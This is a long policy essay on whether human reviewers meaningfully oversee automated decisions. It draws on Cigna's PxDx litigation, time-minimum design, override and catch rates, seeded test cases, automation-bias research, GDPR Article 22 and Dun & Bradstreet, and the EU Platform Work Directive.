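Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. After publication, according to ProPublica, the company listed four objections, none of which concerned the 1.2 seconds. They were that refusing payment was different from refusing care, that the article had wrongly described doctors as having an incentive to refuse, that any savings went to clients, and that PxDx did not apply to all claims. ProPublica replied that its article had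 not made the statements about care and incentives, and had said that PxDx covered only some claims.

Cigna has disputed the figure in court. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in the paragraph containing the figure, and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the company called the figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said that the doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical literature.

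The patients had sued in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California excluded three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that it had not used the system on them and they had offered no evidence that it had. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It allowed two claims to continue, one alleging that Cigna breached its duty to the members of its health plans and one under California's unfair competition law.

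The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Data protection law draws a similar distinction between meaningful involvement and rubber-stamping, although the judge relied on the wording of the plans. At this stage of a case, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so this one has not established how long the doctors took.

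A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to both sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna's response is due on 11 January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

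Cigna set times for other work too. According to a later ProPublica article, reprinted by the US doctors' organisation PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge. One doctor recalled that medical directors had complained they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. An organisation can therefore have precise time standards but no minimum, if the standards exist to stop reviewers from taking too long.

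### Whether less time changes the decisions

Giving reviewers less time can change their decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from the US patent office, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Naito cites research finding that they then search less for earlier inventions, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

Promotions don't isolate the effect of time as a controlled experiment would, because promoted examiners also have higher rank and more experience. Experience could explain why they search less, since they may know where to look, and why they grant more patents, if they had been too strict before. But it should not make the patents they grant less valid, so the shorter time is the more likely cause of that decline.

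The finding also suggests which way reviewers will err. A patent examiner has to find a reason to refuse an application, so more applications get through when examiners have less time. A reviewer at the benefits agency likewise has to find a reason to stop a suspension, so shorter reviews should lead to more suspensions, including wrongful ones. Naito doesn't give the size of the effect, and patent applications are very different from benefit files, so the research can't show how many more errors reviewers would make with three fewer minutes.

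The evidence on time pressure among people who work with automated advice is less direct. The EDPS relies on a 2017 paper by Cummings about decision-support systems, particularly in aviation. Cummings argues that automation bias can get worse when time is critical. Unlike pilots, who have little time because the aircraft is moving, benefits reviewers are usually short of time because someone has set a target, which the agency can change.

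The agency can measure the effect on its own files. It could take 400 past cases with known right answers, remove anything that reveals those answers, and give reviewers 12 minutes per case for a random half and six for the rest. Reviewers should see the score and the proposal this time, as they do in daily work. If they misjudged 10 per cent of the files with 12 minutes and 20 per cent with six, the true difference would probably lie between 3 and 17 percentage points. The test would take ten reviewers one day. If the agency had been allowing more time than reviewers need, the error rate would be about the same in both halves.

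### Can an expert be fast and right?

Cigna's argument that good coverage policies let doctors work quickly has some merit. Experienced people recognise familiar cases at a glance, so a rule that treated every quick decision as careless would penalise the best reviewers.

Experience speeds up judgement much more than it speeds up access to the facts. Even a highly skilled benefits reviewer cannot know the name on a wage record without opening it. The minimum review time therefore consists mostly of opening, reading and comparing documents.

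A few seconds may be enough for a review if everything relevant fits on one screen and the rule is fixed, for example if the only question is whether a diagnosis code is on a list. But the software has already made that comparison, and a doctor who repeats it adds little apart from a signature. A doctor could add knowledge of the patient, but two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. So Cigna's doctors may have applied the policy correctly in seconds, but they could hardly have noticed a patient it didn't fit.

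To tell whether fast reviewers are skilled or are approving proposals unread, the agency has to test them on files that contain errors. Their accuracy on ordinary cases isn't enough, because if 95 per cent of the agency's proposals are correct, someone who approves them all unread is right 95 per cent of the time. If reviewers who work faster than the minimum time find as many errors in the test files as their slower colleagues, the minimum is too high and the agency should lower it.

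### When a minimum produces waiting

Disabling the "approve" button for the first three minutes enforces a minimum time, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers spend that time on the case. Reviewers who used to approve a case after 30 seconds can open the file, answer their email and approve the case when the button becomes available. If they do this with 240 cases a day, the agency pays for ten hours of waiting that don't benefit claimants.

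The log can help show whether reviewers are just waiting for the minimum time to pass. In the trial, review times for simple cases would be spread over many minutes, with few close to the minimum. If 200 of the day's reviews last between 3:00 and 3:10 minutes and hardly any last between 3:10 and 3:20, reviewers are probably waiting. The events within each review are further evidence. A reviewer who opens the wage record after 40 seconds and a letter after 90 may be working, but one who does nothing until the button becomes active probably isn't.

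A better design leaves the button active and uses the minimum time to decide which approvals go back into the queue. The software would hold any suspension that a reviewer approved in less than the minimum, and a second reviewer would examine it from the beginning. If all 240 were simple cases, the second reviews would take six people a full day, which is roughly the time the first reviewers saved by not reviewing the cases properly. A reviewer who had read the file on paper could say so, and the agency could check a few of these explanations.

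Some reviewers will still learn to stay just above the three-minute limit. The agency can discourage this by also sending a random sample of longer reviews to a second reviewer.

### What very short and very long times can prove

If the log is complete and an approval took less than the minimum time, the reviewer must have skipped at least one required step. An inspector can establish this without knowing what the reviewer was thinking or whether the decision was correct. Most of the 240 fast approvals at the agency may well be correct, because most of the system's proposals are, but the claimants in all 240 cases did not get the review that the agency says it carries out.

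A short review time doesn't show who is at fault. A reviewer who has to finish 90 files in a 360-minute day has an average of four minutes for each, and will have to rush some to leave enough time for the difficult ones. Before the agency blames anyone, it should check that day's caseload and targets.

Long review times prove much less, since a reviewer can spend all 12 minutes on a file and still follow the score or a savings target. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system, which either was or was not designed to reduce bias. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study did not test time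 limits, but more time would not necessarily solve this problem.

An inspector with access to the agency's log should therefore start with the approvals that took less than the minimum time, since that is enough evidence that the review was incomplete. For the rest, the inspector has to find out whether the reviewers noticed mistakes.

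## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

An inspector checking whether reviewers noticed mistakes will usually get the override rate first, because any log of decisions contains it. The inspector can't use this rate alone to tell careful reviewers from people who change proposals at random.

Suppose 120 of the benefits agency's 1,200 daily proposals are wrong, and two teams review the same 1,200 files. Each team changes 72 proposals. Team A reads the files, and 60 of its changes correct an error while the other 12 stop a correct suspension. Team B picks its 72 at random. Since one proposal in ten is wrong, about seven of its changes correct an error and about 65 don't.

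| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 50% (60 of 120) | 6% (about 7 of 120) |
| False override rate | 1.1% (12 of 1,080) | 6% (about 65 of 1,080) |
| Wrong suspensions that go ahead | 60 | about 113 |
| Wrong outcomes of either kind | 72 | about 178 |

Without review, there would have been 120 wrong outcomes. Team B's work therefore made the decisions less accurate, although it spared seven claimants a wrongful suspension. Both teams have the same override rate, but only Team A meets the EDPS's standard that oversight should improve decisions.

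### What a low override rate can prove

Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make changes, so the override rate limits the share of errors they can catch. If the system is wrong in 10 per cent of proposals and reviewers change 6 per cent, they have caught at most 60 per cent of the errors. To calculate this limit, the agency needs to estimate how often the system is wrong, which it could do by having a second group carefully examine 300 random proposals. If 30 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, a team that changed 1 per cent of proposals could have caught at most one error in seven.

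A high override rate proves nothing of the kind, since all the changes could be in the wrong places.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that advisers using Poland's system for profiling job seekers changed only 0.58 per cent of the profiles, though 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed at least one. The figures are compatible because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two.

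The advisers probably didn't agree with the other 99 per cent, given their workloads and their fear of being questioned. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 80 per cent of local job centres wanted the system changed and 44 per cent found it useless in their daily work. We can't calculate the share of wrong profiles that advisers caught from the override rate alone, because we also need to know how many profiles were wrong. If 5 per cent were wrong, advisers corrected at most 12 per cent of them.

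The Polish override rate also leaves out what advisers did before the software calculated a profile. The software answered eight of its 24 questions from existing records. The adviser interviewed the person and answered the rest from a fixed list of options. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so advisers who met a homeless person ticked something else, such as "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, and that choice affected the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that this discretion was invisible in the computer system. The override rate alone therefore understates how much advisers influenced the results, for better or worse.

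A clerk at the benefits agency can also prevent an error without an override, by correcting a wage record before the system scores it. The agency should count such corrections separately.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch most errors by distrusting every proposal, or avoid false overrides by trusting every proposal, without being able to tell right proposals from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people judge uncertain evidence, separates that ability (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence a person wants before acting (*response bias*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

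The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. For Team A, z is 0 for the catch rate and −2.29 for the false override rate, so d′ is 2.29. Team B's two rates are equal, so its d′ is 0, which is what guessing produces. The formula assumes that the evidence in right and wrong cases follows two bell curves of the same width. Benefit files may not fit that assumption well, so the agency should use d′ to compare teams or versions of a process and not treat it as a grade.

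Suppose managers tell Team A to stop a suspension as soon as there is reasonable doubt. If its sensitivity stays at 2.29 and its catch rate rises to 80 per cent, its false override rate rises to 7.4 per cent. The team now catches 96 errors and misses 24, but it also stops about 80 correct suspensions. Total wrong outcomes rise from 72 to 104, while the number of claimants who wrongly lose their income falls from 60 to 24. Whether 36 fewer wrongful suspensions are worth 68 more overpayments is a policy question, and an agency that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy unknowingly answers no, because that measure counts both kinds of error equally.

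The theory also predicts that reviewers will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should require more evidence to reject a proposal when nearly all proposals are correct. With Team A's sensitivity, such a reviewer would catch 87 per cent of errors if half the proposals were wrong, 57 per cent if one in ten were, and only 19 per cent if one in a hundred were. The formula assumes an ideal reviewer, and real staff may behave differently. But these figures suggest that improving the system can lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its remaining errors, and that a test in which half the files are wrong will overstate the share reviewers catch when errors are rarer.

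### Preparing seeded cases

Team A's catch rate was easy to calculate because the example specified which proposals were wrong. A real agency doesn't know this, so it needs seeded cases. Airport security uses a well-established version of this method, called threat image projection. Software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. The agency's task is harder because people can disagree about whether a suspension is wrong more easily than about whether an image shows a gun.

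The agency first has to choose realistic errors. Mistakes that a tester invents are often easier to spot than those the system makes. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If reviewers miss 40 per cent of the system's errors but only 20 per cent of the invented ones, the ratio is 2, and a test with invented errors would make them look much better than they are. Reviewers may miss more of the system's own errors because some files are difficult for software and people alike, and because a reviewer who sees the system's answer first may adopt its mistake.

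The best source of test errors is therefore the agency's own past decisions, including suspensions it reversed after an objection. Because someone eventually found those errors, the agency should add others that were found only by carefully rechecking random files.

Next, the agency must establish the right answer for each case. Two experienced officials could decide the case separately, with the full file and without the score. The agency would keep the case only if they agreed and could point to the document that settles it. This rule removes the most debatable cases, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat higher than the true rate for the whole caseload.

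Nobody can supply an undisputed answer for some kinds of error. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), discuss a recruitment system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which may count as unfair by the provider's own standard. The person overseeing the system often has discretion to decide whether it is unfair, and the numbers are so small that inviting one more woman would close the gap. If that person accepts the result, it is hard to tell whether automation bias was the reason.

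Reviewers must not recognise the test, so each seeded file needs an ordinary case number, ordinary dates and the usual letters, and should enter the queue at an unpredictable time. Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but only a few people who don't review cases should know which files they are. A seeded file is no longer useful once a reviewer has discussed it with colleagues. Ghanem warns that anyone who learns the contents of a test set can prepare for it, and recommends keeping such sets confidential and rotating them.

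A test must never stop anyone's payments. The agency can write files about invented claimants, or alter old files until they no longer identify anyone. It can then block the case numbers of these files in the payment system and in the software that sends letters. It should try this out with a few files before the first real test. If a reviewer asks a claimant's employer for a payslip, a tester has to answer in the employer's place. The agency also needs to leave the test cases out of the official figures for the queue and the override rate.

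Scoring is simple if the agency sets the rule beforehand. Reviewers catch an error if they stop or postpone the suspension because of that error. If they stop the suspension for an unrelated reason, the outcome is right but they have not found the error, and the agency should record this separately.

A missed error needs some investigation, because more training would not fix every cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists as its first precondition that people can detect the relevant cues. The case log can help show where the review failed. If a reviewer approved a suspension based on someone else's wages and never opened the wage record, the cue was never on the screen. If the reviewer opened the record and still approved, the name may be too small to notice or the reviewer may have stopped looking. If the reviewer wrote "name differs" and approved anyway,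 they more likely misunderstood the rule or were afraid to disagree.

To measure false overrides, the agency can either also include correct files in the test or have a second person examine the changes that reviewers make in their daily work. Examining all 72 of Team A's changes would take 2.4 working days, so a random sample may be enough.

### How many seeded cases are enough

The number of cases depends on how precise the result has to be. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, at 95 per cent confidence, the agency needs about

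n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If the expected catch rate is 80 per cent and the margin is eight percentage points, the test requires 96 wrong decisions. If reviewers then catch 77 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 72 and 88 per cent. Halving the margin to four points would require four times as many wrong decisions.

A much smaller test is nearly worthless. If reviewers catch eight errors out of ten, that is also 80 per cent, but their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

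If the agency seeded five cases a day, it would have its 96 cases in about four weeks. Reviewing them would take 19 hours in total, and the share of wrong proposals would rise from 10.0 to 10.4 per cent, too little for reviewers to notice. Seeding all 96 in one day would nearly double the number of errors in the queue, which might make reviewers more watchful than usual.

Reviewers can catch most errors overall and still miss most errors of one type. Suppose 72 of the test files contained another person's wages and 24 contained an arrears payment. If reviewers caught 69 of the wage errors and eight of the arrears errors, they would have caught 77 of 96 overall but missed two thirds of the arrears errors. The agency would need a separate test of similar size for each type of error to measure each catch rate to within eight percentage points.

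The result also applies to the team, not to individual reviewers, because 96 cases among 48 reviewers is only two each. A manager who disciplined everyone who missed one would mostly be punishing people for bad luck.

Seeded cases can only contain errors that somebody has thought of. Examining a random sample of finished reviews can reveal others, but measuring the catch rate this way would take 32 working days of review time instead of a little over three, because the agency would have to examine about 960 files to find 96 wrong proposals. It makes sense to use seeded cases to measure the catch rate and a smaller random sample to look for unfamiliar errors and estimate how many there are.

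That estimate is needed to interpret the catch rate. With 120 errors a day, a team that catches 80 per cent still lets 24 wrongful suspensions through, or about 6,000 in a year of 250 working days. Correcting the outdated wage records at their source might help more claimants than any improvement in the reviewers.

### How automated advice changes people's decisions

Seeing a proposed decision changes how reviewers judge a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which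 participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

If the agency's system is right nine times out of ten, its proposal is evidence, and a sensible reviewer will want a good reason to reject it. Automation bias means giving the proposal more weight than its accuracy justifies, but people can also give it too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) notes that people often perform worse with an automated aid than they could. Earlier research suggests that they require less evidence to agree with the aid than to disagree with it, but that this difference is smaller than it should be.

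The experiment on recruitment and lending at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is relevant to both tendencies. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, to represent work performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender, to represent repaying a loan.

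In the summer of 2023, the human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Part of their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. Those given a system knew which one it was, and those with the generic one had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

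The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but the systems shifted their choices in different ways. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led them to favour men instead. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

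Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the system every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the choices to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to rubber-stamp it.

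These professionals frequently disagreed with the generic system, but its preference for men still affected whom they chose. An agency that relies on override rates could therefore find that its reviewers change a third of all proposals and conclude that they are independent, even though the system's bias affects their decisions.

The experiment is a limited guide for the benefits agency. It is better evidence about bias than about missed mistakes, because participants chose between two short profiles instead of checking a proposed decision against a file of documents, and so had no factual errors to find. Some participants also criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations.

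The agency can also use seeded cases to test for bias, for example by planting the same error in pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality. If each group had 96 files, and reviewers caught 85 per cent of the errors in one group and 65 per cent in the other, the true gap would probably lie between 8 and 32 percentage points. The agency should compare false overrides in the same way, because Gaudeul and colleagues found that people override a system partly to suit their own preferences.

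### Whether the remedies work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) reports that training reviewers and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent effects on oversight. On some tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the software narrowed the choice to a few options and the person had to pick one. A benefits agency should be wary of this method, because the right answer for an unusual claimant may be an option the software left out.

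Sterz and colleagues also relay the more basic objection that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to decide better than human experts, so it isn't obvious how those experts could correct it. The benefits agency has a good reply, because its reviewers don't need to compare thousands of incomes better than the system does. They only need to look at a document that the system misread or never had. The reply is weaker if the reviewer and the system have the same data, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

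Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the system's output is a popular and relatively promising remedy, but its effect on reviewers who check a machine's work is uncertain. Ghanem hypothesises that reviewers who commit to a judgement first will share fewer of the machine's blind spots, and cites two earlier studies that support this indirectly. The hypothesis is false if the order makes no measurable difference.

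The agency can use its own past cases to test whether reviewers catch more wrong proposals when they record a judgement before seeing the proposal. Forty reviewers each examine 20 cases, ten with a wrong proposal and ten with a correct one. They see the proposal immediately for half of each kind, chosen at random, and only after recording a judgement for the rest. The test takes each reviewer four hours, at 12 minutes per case, and yields 200 reviews of wrong proposals under each condition. If reviewers caught 50 per cent of wrong proposals when they saw the proposal first and 65 per cent when they recorded a judgement first, the true improvement would probably lie between 5 and 25 percentage points.

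The false override rate helps explain the improvement. If it stayed at 5 per cent, d′ would have risen from about 1.6 to 2.0, and reviewers would have become better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. If it rose from 5 to 10 per cent, d′ would hardly have changed, and reviewers would only have become more suspicious. The agency could have achieved that more cheaply by instructing them to stop doubtful suspensions.

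Seeded cases can improve review as well as measure it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants were asked about their experience, and people complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the system's had been right. Benefits reviewers, similarly, rarely hear what became of a claimant. With a seeded case, the agency can tell the reviewer the answer straight away. Ghanem recommends seeded faults partly to keep people in the habit of checking. The agency would have to continue the tests, though, because the catch rate from a month of regular feedback may fall once the feedback stops.

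### Green's demand for evidence before use

Green doubts that better working conditions can make oversight policies work. Of the 41 policies in the survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, as data protection law does. The rest make other demands on the people involved. Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the functions these policies expect of them.

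A second objection follows from the first. If a policy permits a questionable algorithm on condition that a person checks it, but the person can't, the policy makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. On this view, a human reviewer can be worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to defend the algorithm on its own merits.

The first objection is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Many of Green's examples concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime if released. A judge cannot look up the answer in a document, whereas a benefits reviewer can open a wage record and see whose name is on it. Research on people who second-guess predictions therefore may not apply to people who check facts, and the mixed results that Sterz and colleagues report suggest that the task matters.

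Seeded cases work best for the same factual checks, because the agency can plant a known error, such as a wrong name in a file. Nobody can know in advance that a prediction about one defendant is wrong, since even a person with a very low risk may reoffend. So the method is least useful in the cases where Green's doubts are strongest.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, whoever oversees it. Otherwise, the agency would have to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the published justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Walter likewise argues that people should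 monitor AI only if they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

Green would consider it too late to test reviewers with seeded cases in the daily queue, because the system is already deciding about real people. Using the same cases in a trial before launch would meet the demand for evidence about oversight, if reviewers worked under the caseload and deadlines they would later face. A trial without distractions or time limits would show only their best performance.

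To show that the algorithm improves people's decisions, the agency also has to give the same files to officials who work without the system. Suppose the system alone produces 120 wrong outcomes in 1,200 cases, and the system with Team A produces 72. The reviewers have improved on the system, but if officials without the system would have made only 60 mistakes, using it has made the agency's decisions worse. The agency might still want the system because it is faster, but could no longer claim that the system is more accurate.

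There are practical reasons not to require such tests everywhere. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare them with checklists, which might cover whether overseers have had training or whether there is a stop button. Checklists take few resources, but an organisation can tick every item while its reviewers miss most errors. Tests measure directly whether reviewers catch errors. However, they require people who know how to run experiments, their results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after the software or staff change. One compromise Langer, Lazar and Baum mention is to start with a checklist and test where its result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

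The work involved is a weak reason for the benefits agency not to run the test. Testing 96 cases would take 19 hours of review time, plus perhaps several weeks to prepare the files, while the system affects 1,200 people a day. A test of that size would be harder for a small charity that makes 30 automated decisions a month. If it seeded five cases a month, it would need more than a year and a half to reach 96, and by then it might have replaced the software. The charity could instead share test files with similar organisations, or have its few reviewers work through a set of past cases in one week.

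A good test result can't meet the rest of Green's demand. Reviewers may catch every planted error in a system that applies an unjust rule correctly, and a published catch rate of 80 per cent could give such a system the false legitimacy that Green describes. The agency should therefore publish the number of wrongful suspensions that reviewers still miss, along with the kinds of error it tested and the version of the system. Before the trial, it should also set a minimum catch rate and commit to keeping the system off if reviewers fall below it.

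## Reviewing a decision after the person contests it

After Team A finished its 1,200 files, 1,128 suspensions went ahead, and 60 of them were wrong. The agency now depends mostly on claimants to find those mistakes, because the second kind of review, human intervention, starts only when someone asks for it.

Suppose 54 of the 60 claimants receive the agency's letter, 36 understand from it that they can object, 24 do so, and the second reviewer corrects 20 of those decisions. Forty people still don't get money they were due. A perfect second reviewer would help only four more. A letter clear enough for all 54 to understand would help ten more, if people then objected and succeeded at the same rates. The agency should therefore start by improving its letters and forms if it wants this review to reach more people.

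### What the law guarantees

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention in a solely automated decision, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. This provision applies only if the organisation relies on a contract or on explicit consent. A benefits agency usually relies on a law instead, so a claimant in the EU may have to look in that law for the right to a human review.

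The UK's Article 22C, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, covers every significant decision that is solely automated, including those a law authorises. It gives people the same three rights and also requires the organisation to inform them about the decision. Ministers can make regulations that add safeguards or rule out inadequate ones.

In law enforcement, the Act allows a police force to withhold all four safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review doesn't depend on a request, so it also covers people who would never have asked.

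In its draft guidance, the ICO explains what Article 22C requires in practice. The information the organisation gives must be about the person's own case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. When it tells the person the decision, it must explain how to challenge it. The reviewer should have the same training and authority as someone involved before the decision, and have access to all the original data and any new evidence from the person. The organisation should record how the reviewer examined the decision and monitor the outcomes.

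The draft does not require the second reviewer to be someone new. The agency should choose someone new anyway, since the person who approved a suspension may be inclined to defend it. The agency could also have the new reviewer read the claimant's evidence before the first reviewer's reasons.

The organisation must respond within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must tell the person and explain why within the first month. Article 22C does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so a claimant could go three months without payments even if the agency meets the deadline.

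The agency could resume payments as soon as someone objects. If 25 people object and 24 of them were due the money, this costs little. But more people would then object, including some with no case, so the agency would need to decide objections quickly.

### What an explanation has to contain

A claimant who doesn't know why their payments stopped can hardly say what is wrong with the decision. The leading EU judgment on this point is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she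 was creditworthy.

An expert appointed by that court thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. It based this on the GDPR's right of access, and reasoned that people can't properly use their rights under Article 22(3) if they don't understand the reasons for a decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must explain its system even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If the explanation would involve trade secrets, a court can consider the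 matter in closed proceedings, according to a summary in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The benefits agency might write, "We would not have stopped your payments if your wages for March had been below £700." That would help a claimant who can prove lower wages. But a claimant whose file contains another person's wages needs to see the employer's name. The CJEU treats this as a separate matter, because people use their right to see their data to check whether it is correct. A good letter would therefore state the employer, month, amount and limit, and say which documents could change the outcome.

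### Stronger rights for platform workers

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign these workers tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives them more protection than the GDPR does, but each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect.

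The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, grants a right to an explanation and a review of decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*. A courier can therefore ask for a review even if a manager was meaningfully involved in the decision. Platforms have much less incentive to describe a token check as a real one, because doing so doesn't release them from this duty.

Article 10 requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. The directive gives no number, so a platform would need a calculation like the benefits agency's to show that it has enough people. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so. Polish job centre advisers might have corrected more profiles if they had had this protection.

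The platform must also evaluate the effects of these decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system.

The same article requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, restricting an account includes limiting access to work assignments. Unlike the GDPR, the article makes no exceptions for contracts or consent. But it doesn't specify how thoroughly the person must examine the case, so rubber-stamping could be as much of a problem here as it is at the benefits agency.

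Article 11 sets out what the worker can expect:

- The platform must explain any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and provide a contact person who can discuss it.
- For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review, it must reply in writing within two weeks, precisely and with adequate reasons.
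- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

The deadline for correcting an unlawful suspension can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply but only until 15 March to correct an unlawful suspension. To be sure of meeting both deadlines, the platform has to look for mistakes without waiting for requests.

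Article 11 does not apply to self-employed workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. They have to rely on that regulation's procedures instead, but a human being must still decide whether to suspend them.

The directive also requires member states to protect workers from retaliation for using these rights. If a worker establishes facts in court that suggest they were dismissed for this reason, the platform generally has to prove that it dismissed them for a different one. This should encourage people to make requests when they would otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing their work.

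Most member states have yet to put these rights fully into law. Only four of the 27 met the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing the necessary laws, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The Hungarian news site 444 listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect.

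In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Czech draft is further along, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing another directive late. Until a country passes its law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

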